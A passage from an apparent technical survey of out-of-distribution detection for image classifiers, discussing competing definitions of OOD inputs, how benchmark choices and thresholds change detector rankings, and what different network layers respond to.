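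Their main example is a classifier that sorts skin lesions into malignant and benign. It was trained on photographs without ink marks, but doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion. Accuracy fell by 20 percentage points on photographs with purple ink and by 9 on those with black ink. Ink doesn't change whether a lesion is malignant or benign, so a detector meant to flag only new classes should accept all these photographs.

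This is good evidence that covariate shift can matter, but it does not show which individual photographs are unreliable. Doctors may also have marked lesions that were already harder to classify. The most harmful ink is not necessarily the easiest to detect, since across ink colors the loss of accuracy had a correlation of only 0.39 with the AUROC of a detector based on feature distance.

Anthony and colleagues acknowledge that covariate shifts range from harmless to disabling and that researchers have not agreed on which ones count as out-of-distribution. They therefore state which changes they count in each experiment.

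### Errors instead of origins

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, propose to ignore where an input came from. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, the scope of the classifier is

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

A perfect detector would accept every input in this set and reject all others. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection and regard OOD detection as a proxy for it.

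One experiment brightened CIFAR-10 test images in steps. The network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, to 55.2% at a factor of 3 and to 37.9% at a factor of 4. Because the decline is gradual, it is hard to say at which factor the images become out-of-distribution.

Suppose that someone decides to count every brightened image as out-of-distribution and builds a perfect detector for them. The accuracies imply the following results for 1,000 original and 1,000 brightened images:

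| Brightness factor | Correct answers rejected | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 804 | 76% |
| 3 | 552 | 88% |
| 4 | 379 | 91% |

The detector makes no mistakes by its own standard, but it rejects hundreds of correct answers and accepts the 63 original images that the network gets wrong.

New classes cause fewer problems, because the classifier always gets them wrong, so rejecting them never discards a correct answer. Still, in at least half of 18 experiments by Guérin and colleagues, a simulated perfect detector of new classes missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors. The share it misses depends on how often new classes appear. If only 1% of inputs show new classes and the classifier gets 6.3% of the others wrong, a perfect detector catches about 14% of all errors.

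The goal also affects which detector ranks highest. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors using 27 out-distributions and two network architectures, and the detectors ranked differently at detecting out-distribution inputs than at detecting errors. The goal also affects how to build a detector. Many detectors treat all training images as examples of normal inputs, including those that the classifier gets wrong. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the share of errors caught by one simple detector from 75% to 77% on average, with almost no loss of precision.

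An advantage of this definition is that anyone with labeled test data can check it. However, the set of inputs to reject depends on the classifier and changes whenever someone retrains it. The definition also handles lucky guesses badly. If ink covers a lesion completely, a classifier with two possible answers may still be right half the time, and a perfect error detector would accept the correct guesses.

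To fix this, the detector could reject inputs on which the classifier is *likely* to be wrong, given what the image shows. If a lesion were completely hidden, the classifier would have about a 50% chance of being wrong, so the detector would reject the image whatever the classifier answered. With this change, the position of Guérin and colleagues would differ little from that of Anthony and colleagues, who themselves cite the idea of a model's scope.

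Guérin and colleagues also consider calling a set of images out-of-distribution if the network's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. With a limit of 75%, a brightness factor of 3 would make the set out-of-distribution, while a factor of 2 would not. This rule removes the ambiguity, but it applies to whole sets of images, and a detector has to judge each image separately.

### Semantics as a contrast

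The definitions so far take for granted which parts of an image are content and which are appearance. Zhang and Wischik instead link semantics to the problem of telling two datasets apart, so that content is whatever distinguishes the training data from a named alternative.

Suppose that P consists of cats on grass. If Q consists of dogs on grass, the grass contributes about equally to both densities and cancels in the log-likelihood ratio $\log q(x) - \log p(x)$, so the animal is the content. If Q instead consists of cats on carpets, the cat cancels and the background is the content.

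The animal classifier's three inputs would probably fare as follows:

- If Q consists of sharp photographs of other animals, the detector rejects the otter and accepts the blurred cat. Its response to the house number is hard to predict, because both densities are tiny there.
- If Q consists of blurred photographs of the familiar animals, the detector rejects the blurred cat but has no reason to reject the otter.
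- If Q consists of house numbers, the detector rejects the house number and accepts both animals.

A builder who wants to reject all three can use a weighted average of their densities as $q$. The builder still has to decide which alternative to use, but this approach makes the choice explicit.

### What a classifier's outputs measure

Common detectors may measure something other than whether an input is out-of-distribution, whichever definition a builder prefers. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Position* about detectors that rely on a classifier trained only on in-distribution data. Confidence indicates how strongly the classifier favors one of its classes, and feature distance indicates whether an input produces unusual features, but neither is the probability that the input came from another distribution.

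Their example is a classifier that separates cats from dogs and then receives a picture of an airplane. An airplane looks nothing like either animal, but the classifier has learned only what separates the two. If it treats pointed ears as evidence for "cat", for instance, it might treat pointed wings the same way, and could confidently label the airplane a cat.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, the extended version of the paper, tests the argument on CIFAR-10. The researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it learned to classify with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. As the OOD score they used the Mahalanobis distance, a common measure of feature distance:

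$$S(x) = \min_c\,(z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

Here $z$ contains the features of the input, $\mu_c$ is their average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary in the training data. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, because training had never required the network to tell them apart.

Even when the features contain the necessary information, it may be unclear which of them a detector should use. In ImageNet experiments, researchers kept only the directions in feature space that best revealed a particular out-distribution. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen for one out-distribution made detection worse on others, so the builder would have to know Q to choose them.

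Confidence can also be low on in-distribution images. Many ImageNet photographs, for example, show several objects, so more than one label could be correct. With these photographs as the in-distribution and new classes as Q, confidence-based detectors had an AUROC of only about 0.6. Whether this is a failure depends on the definition of out-of-distribution. Li and colleagues count it as a mistake to reject an ambiguous photograph from the training distribution, while Guérin and colleagues would want to reject it whenever the classifier gets it wrong. Uncertainty about the class is much closer to the right measure for finding errors.

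Li and colleagues call part of the detection error irreducible. They estimate this part by training a linear classifier to separate in-distribution features from out-distribution features, and even this classifier makes mistakes. "Irreducible" is too strong, since a nonlinear classifier might do better, and earlier layers may contain information that the final features lack. Still, the dog experiment shows that the problem is real and that a better formula applied to the same features may not solve it.

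Adding a background class for outliers can be an incomplete remedy. The researchers trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the background class. It assigned bottles and cans to that class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

### Two published responses

Two papers from 2026 discuss the argument, and neither rejects its main point. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes its findings as complementary. It traces one apparent detection failure to a faulty benchmark, whose out-distribution included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some failures therefore result from bad test data and disappear when the test is corrected, unlike those caused by the overlap between cats and dogs.

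Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, agree that a classifier's uncertainty is not enough. If several networks are all confident in the same wrong answer, combining them does not reveal the problem. They propose also modeling the density $p(x)$ of the inputs and multiplying it by the probability of the predicted label.

Li and colleagues doubt that this will work, because $p(x)$ alone does not determine the likelihood ratio. Aldomà and colleagues support their proposal with an experiment on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% house numbers. Weighting the predictions by the "true" input density made it easier to discard misclassified images. They note that this density is unavailable in practice, so the experiment shows only what an ideal estimate might achieve. On the same pair of datasets, the density learned by Glow misleadingly gave house numbers a higher likelihood than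 CIFAR-10 images.

### What training in a single domain discards

The airplane example suggests that a classifier may ignore even obvious differences if they don't help separate its classes. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) try to prove that this must happen when all training images come from one domain, such as X-rays or satellite photographs.

They split an input $x$ into two independent parts. The domain features $x_d$ show what kind of image it is, and the class features $x_y$ show which class it belongs to. They then assume that training minimizes

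$$I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y)$$

where $z$ stands for the network's features, $y$ for the label, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term penalizes features that retain a lot of information about the input, and the second rewards features that help to predict the label. The constant $\beta$ sets the balance.

If every training image is an X-ray, knowing this does not help predict the disease. Keeping this information in the features increases the penalty without increasing the reward. The best features therefore satisfy $I(x_d; z) = 0$, meaning they contain no information about the domain. Yang, Kar and colleagues call this domain feature collapse. For example, they suggest that a classifier might label Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores color.

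To test the idea, they fine-tuned networks on datasets that each cover a single domain, including colon tissue, satellite photographs and playing cards. They held back a third of the classes as one out-distribution and used images from other domains, such as handwritten digits and chest X-rays, as another. The table gives average AUROCs for one type of network.

| Detector | Unseen classes, same domain | Other domains |
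|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 0.783 | 0.874 |
| Mahalanobis distance in the classifier's features | 0.784 | 0.944 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance in general-purpose features | 0.651 | 0.996 |
| General-purpose filter, then nearest neighbors in the classifier's features | 0.758 | 0.992 |

The general-purpose features come from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on a large, varied collection of images. They separate domains almost perfectly but are poor at finding unseen classes within a domain. Combining them with the classifier's features works well for both. The satellite classifier's confidence was worse at detecting images from other domains (49.8% FPR95) than unseen types of satellite photograph (41.3%), although a person would find the other domains far easier to spot.

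The experiments support a weaker claim than the theorem. Real training does not compress features this completely, and Yang, Kar and colleagues say that they did not measure the lost information directly. Detection could also be poor because the detector fails to use information that the features still contain. In their experiments, the Mahalanobis distance detects other domains much better than confidence does in the same network. This suggests that confidence leaves some information unused, so the collapse is probably partial.

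Training a classifier only on animal photographs does little to make it learn how animals differ from house numbers, but every definition that targets new classes requires the detector to reject house numbers. Choosing such a definition may therefore mean adding a second network whose features retain that difference.

### What a usable specification states

None of these definitions suits every application, so a builder has to specify what the detector is for. A usable specification states the task, the changes to reject, the changes to tolerate, and the cost of each kind of error. Two invented projects show how the answers can differ:

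| | Wildlife camera | Skin-lesion classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Name the species for a population count | Sort lesions into malignant and benign |
| Reject | Unlisted species and pictures without animals | Unlisted conditions and lesions hidden by ink or blur |
| Tolerate | Blur, rain and darkness, if accuracy stays above 80% | Small differences in lighting |
| Cost of rejecting a good input | A volunteer checks one more picture | A doctor examines one more lesion |
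| Cost of accepting a bad input | One wrong entry in the count | Possibly a missed cancer |

The costs determine the threshold. Let $C_r$ be the cost of rejecting an input that the detector should accept, and $C_a$ the cost of accepting one that it should reject. If Q contains exactly the inputs to reject and makes up a share $\alpha$ of all inputs, the expected cost is lowest when the detector rejects $x$ if

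$$\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{C_r}{C_a}$$

If $\alpha = 1\%$ and accepting a bad input is as harmful as rejecting a good one, the detector should reject inputs with a likelihood ratio above 99. If accepting a bad input is 20 times as harmful, the threshold drops to about 5.

Improving detection can make a classifier less robust to changes it should tolerate, so those changes need as much attention as the ones it should reject. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, Outlier Exposure improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most new classes but reduced its accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance by more than 10%.

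The specification also determines how to test the detector. If the wildlife camera should tolerate blur, the test images for P should include blurred photographs of familiar animals. If those images were all sharp, a detector that rejects every blurred cat could still reach a perfect AUROC.

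## How much do results depend on the out-distribution used for testing?

Changing the out-distribution can reverse the ranking of two detectors. One example compares two common detectors on the same network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. The energy detector uses the OOD score $-\log\sum_k e^{f_k}$, which is high when the classifier produces no large output for any class. The Mahalanobis detector uses the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average.

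In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) used energy and Mahalanobis as baselines for their own detector. When Q was SSB-Hard, which contains 980 classes from a larger version of ImageNet, energy had an AUROC of 0.721 and Mahalanobis had 0.469, slightly worse than guessing. When Q was Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing, Mahalanobis did better, with 0.906 against 0.854 for energy. The table also includes a nearest-neighbor detector, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of similar training images.

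| Out-distribution | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (classes related to ImageNet's) | 0.721 | 0.469 | 0.564 |
| NINCO (hand-checked photographs of other classes) | 0.797 | 0.613 | 0.758 |
| iNaturalist (photographs of species) | 0.906 | 0.633 | 0.865 |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 0.891 | 0.680 | 0.853 |
| Textures | 0.887 | 0.893 | 0.974 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.968 | 0.896 | 0.999 |
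| Fashion-MNIST | 0.854 | 0.906 | 0.979 |
| COVID (X-rays) | 0.948 | 0.829 | 0.985 |
| Average | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.872 |

In the bottom row, energy is better than Mahalanobis and equal to nearest neighbor. But energy and nearest neighbor differ on every dataset. Energy is better on average over the first four (0.829 against 0.760), and nearest neighbor over the last four (0.984 against 0.914). A benchmark containing only one of these halves would have a clear winner, which would depend on the half chosen.

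Averaging over datasets amounts to choosing an out-distribution. The mean of the eight AUROCs equals the AUROC against a Q that picks one of the eight datasets with equal probability and then draws an image from it. A wildlife camera will probably see unknown animals more often than X-rays, so its builder should give iNaturalist and SSB-Hard more weight, which on this network would favor the energy score.

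The ranking also depends on the network. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer (a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another), Mahalanobis beats energy on all eight datasets, and energy's AUROC against MNIST drops from 0.968 to 0.527. The Mahalanobis detector's poor results on ResNet-50 may be partly fixable. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* cites later work in which rescaling all feature vectors to the same length removed much of the problem on ImageNet. Across the ImageNet models in that analysis, the rescaled version was the best detector in 34% of cases and the original in 6%.

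### Larger comparisons

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods on four in-distributions and found that none was consistently best. Detectors whose ranking changes include ASH, which removes the smaller features and rescales the rest, and ViM, which combines the classifier's outputs with the part of the features that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
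|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.887 | 0.935 | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH ranks last on CIFAR-10 and first on ImageNet. When P is ImageNet, plain confidence does better than nearest neighbor and ViM on near-OOD data but worse than both on far-OOD data.

The benefit of training on example outliers also depends on the test data. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 as outliers for Outlier Exposure. This raised the AUROC from the plain confidence baseline's 0.833 to 0.848 on near-OOD data, but lowered it from 0.901 to 0.890 on far-OOD data. They conclude that outliers help mainly when the test images resemble the training outliers.

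The systematic analysis compares 22 detectors on the near, middle and far groups that it forms with CLIP. It ranks detectors by how well their rejections remove wrong answers, a criterion related to AUROC but not identical to it. On convolutional networks, detectors that use the size of the classifier's raw outputs did best on near-OOD data, while detectors that use the geometry of the features, such as an input's distance from the boundary between two classes, did best on far-OOD data. Fine-tuned transformers did not follow this pattern. For them, the best detectors in the middle group measured how badly a simple model of the training features reconstructs the input's features.

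Coarse groups can hide such differences, just as averages do. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-100, eight detectors tie for the lead if the middle and far groups are merged. If the groups are kept separate, one detector leads in the middle group and two others lead in the far group.

If the best detector depends on both Q and the network, a builder may still be able to use the network to narrow the choice. To test this, the analysis takes eight measurements of the last layer, such as how tightly the features of each class cluster. It trains a simple model on one family of convolutional networks to turn these measurements into a shortlist of about eight detectors. On a second family, the best detector on the shortlist closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the strongest single detector and the best of all 22.

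That comparison favors the shortlist, because finding its best member still requires data from Q. Even random shortlists of the same size closed 30% to 61% of the gap. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as the predicted ones.

### When the familiar images change too

These comparisons vary Q and keep the test images for P the same. Zhang and colleagues instead keep Q fixed and add altered images of familiar classes to P, which they call full-spectrum detection. With ImageNet as P, the added images include blurred and noisy photographs, pictures in other styles, and newly collected photographs. The detector should accept all of them.

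When the familiar images were not all clean, most detectors lost more than 0.10 of AUROC on near-OOD data, and some changed rank, even though the out-distribution was the same. Confidence fell from 0.760 to 0.608. MOS, a method that sorts the classes into broader groups during training, fell only from 0.729 to 0.662 and so overtook confidence.

Part of this decline depends on how a mistake is defined. Zhang and colleagues count every rejected image of a familiar class as a mistake. If the purpose is to catch the classifier's errors, as Guérin and colleagues propose, many of those rejections are correct, because the classifier's accuracy was 76% on the original test images but 54% on the enlarged set.

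A change in conditions can also affect both sides at once. Fog, for instance, obscures familiar and unfamiliar vehicles alike. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, simulated this by applying 15 kinds of severe corruption to ImageNet test images and to five out-distributions. These are some of the average AUROCs for one ImageNet network:

| Detector | Both sides clean | Both sides corrupted |
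|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 0.869 | 0.728 |
| Energy | 0.855 | 0.762 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.759 | 0.378 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.806 | 0.263 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.910 | 0.507 |

Relative Mahalanobis, a refinement of the Mahalanobis distance, was the best existing detector on clean images but no better than guessing on corrupted ones. It is one of eleven existing detectors in the comparison that rely on stored information about the training data. Their average AUROC fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.51 on corrupted ones, while the average for the eight that store no such information fell only from 0.82 to 0.77.

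Lee and colleagues say the first group drops to around 0.5, but its AUROCs range from 0.26 to 0.74. They suggest that the stored information no longer matches the corrupted images. More specifically, an AUROC of 0.263 implies that corrupted ImageNet images usually lie farther from the training features than corrupted foreign images do, so the detector is more likely to reject the ImageNet images, which it should accept, than the foreign ones.

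The features still contain the information needed to separate the two groups. Lee and colleagues drew a line from the average features of the foreign images to those of the familiar ones, and positions along this line separated the groups well under every corruption they show. Computing the averages directly requires labels that a deployed detector does not have, so their method, DART, estimates the averages from a stream of unlabeled test images. It uses the classifier's confidence for a first guess and updates the averages with each batch.

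DART reached an AUROC of 0.891 on the corrupted images and 0.961 on the clean ones. This supports the idea, raised by Garov and Chaudhuri, that batches of test inputs can make detection easier. However, in the main tests half the images in every batch were foreign, and they all came from one dataset. In a separate test with all five out-distributions mixed, the AUROC was 0.681. DART learns about Q while it runs, so it works best when Q is common and uniform enough to learn.

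### The color of an artifact

Even a narrow category such as "ink on the skin" contains easy and hard out-distributions. Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks, including the skin-lesion classifier discussed earlier. Most detectors found ink and other foreign marks more easily when the marks were the same color as the lesions. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

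They call this the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many overlooked someone in a black gorilla costume who walked into view. The effect contradicts the usual assumption that inputs are easier to detect the less they resemble the training data.

Photographs with red ink could differ from those with black ink in ways other than ink color, so Anthony and colleagues ran two controlled tests. In the first, they recolored the color chart in photographs that contained one. Most detectors again did worse when the chart's color differed from that of the lesions.

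The second test used chest X-rays and a classifier trained to detect enlarged hearts, which appear bright. The researchers added small squares to the images and measured how well the Mahalanobis distance detected them. Its AUROC was about 6% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. When they darkened the hearts in all the images and trained new classifiers, the pattern reversed, and the AUROC was about 4% lower for the brightest squares. The squares hadn't changed, so the difference must come from the features the classifiers had learned to use.

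On real skin photographs, a color unlike that of the lesions lowered the AUROC by an average of 7.1 percentage points for detectors based on hidden features and 1.5 points for detectors based on the classifier's output. The smaller drop does not make output-based detectors a better choice, because none of them exceeded an AUROC of 0.77 for color charts in dissimilar colors, while seven of the 17 feature-based detectors still had an AUROC above 0.9. For ink in dissimilar colors, the best detector in each group reached about 0.75.

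Anthony and colleagues attribute the larger drop to how much the features of the training images already vary along the directions that encode color. The Mahalanobis distance gives such directions little weight, so even a large change of color adds little to the OOD score.

As a remedy, they removed the five directions most sensitive to artifact color before computing the distance. They identified these directions on the color charts and tested the method on ink, where it narrowed the gap for several detectors. Randomly changing colors during training was less reliable, and strong changes lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Removing directions requires examples of the artifacts in several colors, and the builder must already suspect that color matters.

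### Which images belong in the test set?

A photograph collected as an example of a new class may also show a familiar object, such as a dog beside an unlisted plant. Suppose that a share $c$ of the supposed out-distribution images are really typical images from P. A detector with a true AUROC of $A$ then appears to have

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-c)\,A + \frac{c}{2}$$

because it can only guess between two images from P. With $c = 10\%$, a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of 0.95 and an FPR95 of 9.5%.

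This formula lowers the results of all good detectors without changing their order. But the order can change if the misplaced images are unusual for P. For example, if a detector rejects a familiar dog because of its odd background, the test would count that mistake as correct.

The remedy is to inspect the images, as Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein did for NINCO, a set of 5,879 images that they manually checked to exclude ImageNet objects. Zhang and colleagues use NINCO in OpenOOD v1.5. For the CIFAR-10 tests, they also removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from a collection of places. Near-OOD detection remains hard even on clean test data. Among the seven baselines that Karmacharya and colleagues ran on ResNet-50, the highest AUROC on NINCO was 0.819.

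Zhang and colleagues exclude two popular test sets of resized pictures because the images contain obvious artifacts. A detector can do well on these sets by recognizing the artifacts, regardless of what the pictures show.

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues argue in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the standard pairs of datasets are arbitrary and nearly solved. They cite a vision transformer with an AUROC above 0.995 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They instead generate test images from the training data. One of their two methods trains a network to produce images that look like the training images but that several classifiers disagree about. They take this disagreement as a sign that an image shows none of the known classes. The leading detectors did consistently worse on the generated images than on the standard pairs.

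These images are a harder test, but they still represent one particular Q, because Mukhoti and colleagues keep only images whose disagreement lies within a chosen range. They therefore discard unfamiliar images to which all the classifiers confidently assign the same wrong label, which may be the most dangerous.

### Tuning on the outliers used for testing

Many detectors have settings that someone must choose, and a researcher who chooses them using samples from Q has told the detector what to expect. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured how much this can inflate results. Their procedure, OD-test, uses three datasets:

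1. The first dataset represents P.
2. The researcher tunes or trains the detector to separate P from a second dataset.
3. The researcher then measures how well the detector separates P from a third dataset, which it has never encountered.

They repeated this for all 308 compatible combinations of three datasets and compared the results with 46 ordinary tests, which use two datasets. The most extreme case was a network trained directly to tell P from the second dataset. It was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy on the third was 68%, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary tests generally exaggerated accuracy most for methods with more freedom to adapt to the tuning outliers. ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues, was the most accurate on large images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

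Zhang and colleagues apply a milder version of the rule in OpenOOD v1.5, which keeps the classes used for tuning out of the test. For CIFAR-10, the tuning images come from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes, and other classes from the same dataset serve as a test set. A detector could still benefit from traits that all Tiny ImageNet pictures share, such as traces of the resizing method. Tuning on a separate dataset, as in OD-test, prevents this.

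### One threshold for every out-distribution

A deployed detector has one threshold, which must work for any input. AUROC covers all thresholds, so a detector can have a high AUROC on every out-distribution even if no single threshold works well on all of them. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier with three ways of setting the threshold in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*. The percentages are the shares of out-distribution images that ODIN accepted as in-distribution.

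| Out-distribution | AUROC | Separate threshold for each dataset | One threshold, accepting 95% of CIFAR-10 | One threshold, tuned on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.991 | 4.7% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.979 | 4.4% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| SVHN | 0.899 | 18.5% | 50.9% | 17.0% |

The average AUROC is 0.956, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the detector also accepts half of the house-number images. Using a separate threshold for each dataset gives better figures, but nobody could achieve them in practice, because choosing the threshold requires knowing which dataset an image comes from before testing it.

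The remedy is to fix the threshold before looking at the test outliers and then report the misses for each out-distribution. FPR95, as defined here, does this because its threshold depends only on P, whereas under the other convention the threshold changes with Q.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also propose a measure, the area under the threshold curve, which rewards detectors whose OOD scores for the two groups lie far apart. A wide gap leaves more room for error in choosing a threshold. But rescaling the OOD scores changes the measure, even when the rescaled detector can make exactly the same decisions as before. The measure is therefore a doubtful basis for comparing detectors.

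A builder can also set the threshold using a separate set of outliers. In the last column of the table, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used CIFAR-100 for this, choosing the threshold at which the share of CIFAR-100 images the detector accepted equaled the share of CIFAR-10 images it rejected. This cut the misses on SVHN from 50.9% to 17.0%, but raised the share of CIFAR-10 images rejected from 5% to 19.6%.

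## What do the different layers of a network respond to?

The early layers of an image network respond mostly to colors, edges and textures, and the later layers to objects and classes. An out-distribution can therefore differ clearly from the in-distribution at one layer and resemble it at another, so the layer a detector uses affects which out-distributions it can detect.

### How features build up with depth

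In a convolutional network, each number in a layer's output depends on only a small patch of the layer before it. If the patches measure 3 by 3, a number in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second layer on 5 by 5, and one in the tenth on 21 by 21. In a photograph of a dog, a 3 by 3 patch can contain an edge or a change of color, but not an ear. Later layers can combine edges into textures such as fur, then textures and outlines into parts such as ears, and finally parts into evidence for "dog".

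Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) measured this progression in *Mysteries of the Deep*, using a 12-layer version of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. On eight datasets, they counted how often each kind of descriptive word matched each layer's features. Matches with words for colors and textures peaked in layers 2 to 5, and matches with words for objects, machines and activities peaked in layers 9 to 12. The pattern was much the same on all eight datasets, so it probably comes more from the network than from the pictures. The peaks are averages, however, and a late layer can still carry information about color.

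Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to mislead a network, also affect early and late layers differently. In *How to know when machine learning does not know*, Papernot and Frosst describe a detector that finds the most similar training images at each layer and checks whether their labels agree with the prediction. For an adversarial example, the similar images found in early layers tend to belong to the correct class and those found in late layers to the wrong one, because the small alteration grows as it passes through the network.

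Three things complicate the simple picture of edges first and classes last. One is the residual connection, which most modern networks use. A layer with a residual connection adds its result to its input:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

The features after the last layer are then the sum of the input to these layers and everything the layers added. Information from an early layer stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

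A vision transformer can also relate any two parts of an image in its first layer, while a convolutional network has to start with small patches. The CLIP network in the word-matching experiment is a transformer, so colors and textures can come first even without that constraint.

The training objective also affects what layers respond to. Meza De la Jara and colleagues compared layers by how closely their patterns of activity matched. In CLIP networks, the similarity fell sharply with the distance between layers, so each stage contributed something different. In networks trained to predict class labels, layers were more alike, whether neighboring or distant, and most of the class information emerged near the end. But the objective doesn't fully explain these differences, because SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, two newer networks that also learned from images and captions, did not behave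 like CLIP.

### Shared and specific features in a generative model

Generative models have a similar hierarchy, which helps explain why Glow gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on. Schirrmeister and colleagues argue that the likelihood depends mostly on features common to all natural images, above all smoothness, and only a little on features specific to one dataset, such as the shapes of its objects.

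To test this, they reduced each image to the differences between each pixel and the average of its neighbors. They estimated how often each difference occurs and added up the log-probabilities over the image. This crude total had a rank correlation above 0.83 with the likelihood under a full Glow model. A small Glow model trained only on 8×8-pixel patches had a correlation above 0.95.

Another experiment separated texture from content. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). The researchers combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. To a person, the result looks like the image that supplied the phases. But its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of the phase image.

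Glow's architecture makes it possible to separate these contributions. The model processes an image at three scales. After each of the first two scales it sets aside part of its numbers as finished and passes on the rest, so the log-likelihood is a sum of three terms:

$$\log p(x) = c_1(x) + c_2(x) + c_3(x)$$

Schirrmeister and colleagues swapped the model's output values between a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number, then ran the model backward. The values from the last scale determined which object appeared in the resulting image. The last term, $c_3$, also depends much more on the training data than the full likelihood does. Glow models trained on different datasets rank images almost identically by full likelihood, but their last terms had an average correlation of only 0.26.

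The table shows the AUROC for a CIFAR-10 model when the OOD score is the negative of the full log-likelihood or of just one of its terms.

| Out-distribution | Full likelihood | First scale | Second scale | Last scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.070 | 0.135 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.507 | 0.535 | 0.600 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.693 | 0.703 | 0.565 | 0.828 |

Dropping the first two terms almost reverses the result on SVHN and requires no second model or example outliers. The improvement on CIFAR-100 is small, so the last scale does not separate classes of similar objects well.

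The architecture influences which features dominate. When Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutions with fully connected layers and trained the model on FashionMNIST, it fitted the clothing images much worse (4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9), but its AUROC against MNIST digits rose from 0.15 to 0.81. A convolutional model favors local patterns, which clothing and digits have in common.

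### A sparse autoencoder at each layer

Karmacharya and colleagues measure how unusual an input's features are at several layers of a classifier. They use sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's features as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number in the list, called a code, stands for one recognizable thing, such as a color or a kind of animal.

The method has four steps:

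1. Choose several layers of a trained classifier and leave the classifier unchanged. For their vision transformer, the researchers chose layers 4, 7, 10 and 13.
2. Train one autoencoder per layer on the features of the training images. Its encoder produces 2,048 numbers and keeps only the largest, 128 in the two earlier layers and 384 in the two later ones. Its decoder must reconstruct the original features from these.
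3. For every class $c$ and layer $\ell$, store the average code $\mu_{c,\ell}$ of the training images.
4. For a new input, find the class $\hat c$ that the classifier predicts, and compare the input's code $z_\ell$ with the average code for that class.

The comparison uses cosine similarity:

$$s_\ell(x) = \frac{z_\ell \cdot \mu_{\hat c,\ell}}{\lVert z_\ell\rVert\,\lVert \mu_{\hat c,\ell}\rVert}$$

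If the average code for "dog" is $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, an input with the same code has a similarity of 1. An input with the code $(0.8, 0, 0.6)$, which lacks the second feature and has an unexpected third one, has a similarity of 0.64. Doubling every number in an input's code doesn't affect its similarity. The detector averages $s_\ell$ over the layers and rejects inputs with a low average. A familiar image that the classifier mislabels will probably have a low average too, because the detector compares it with the wrong class.

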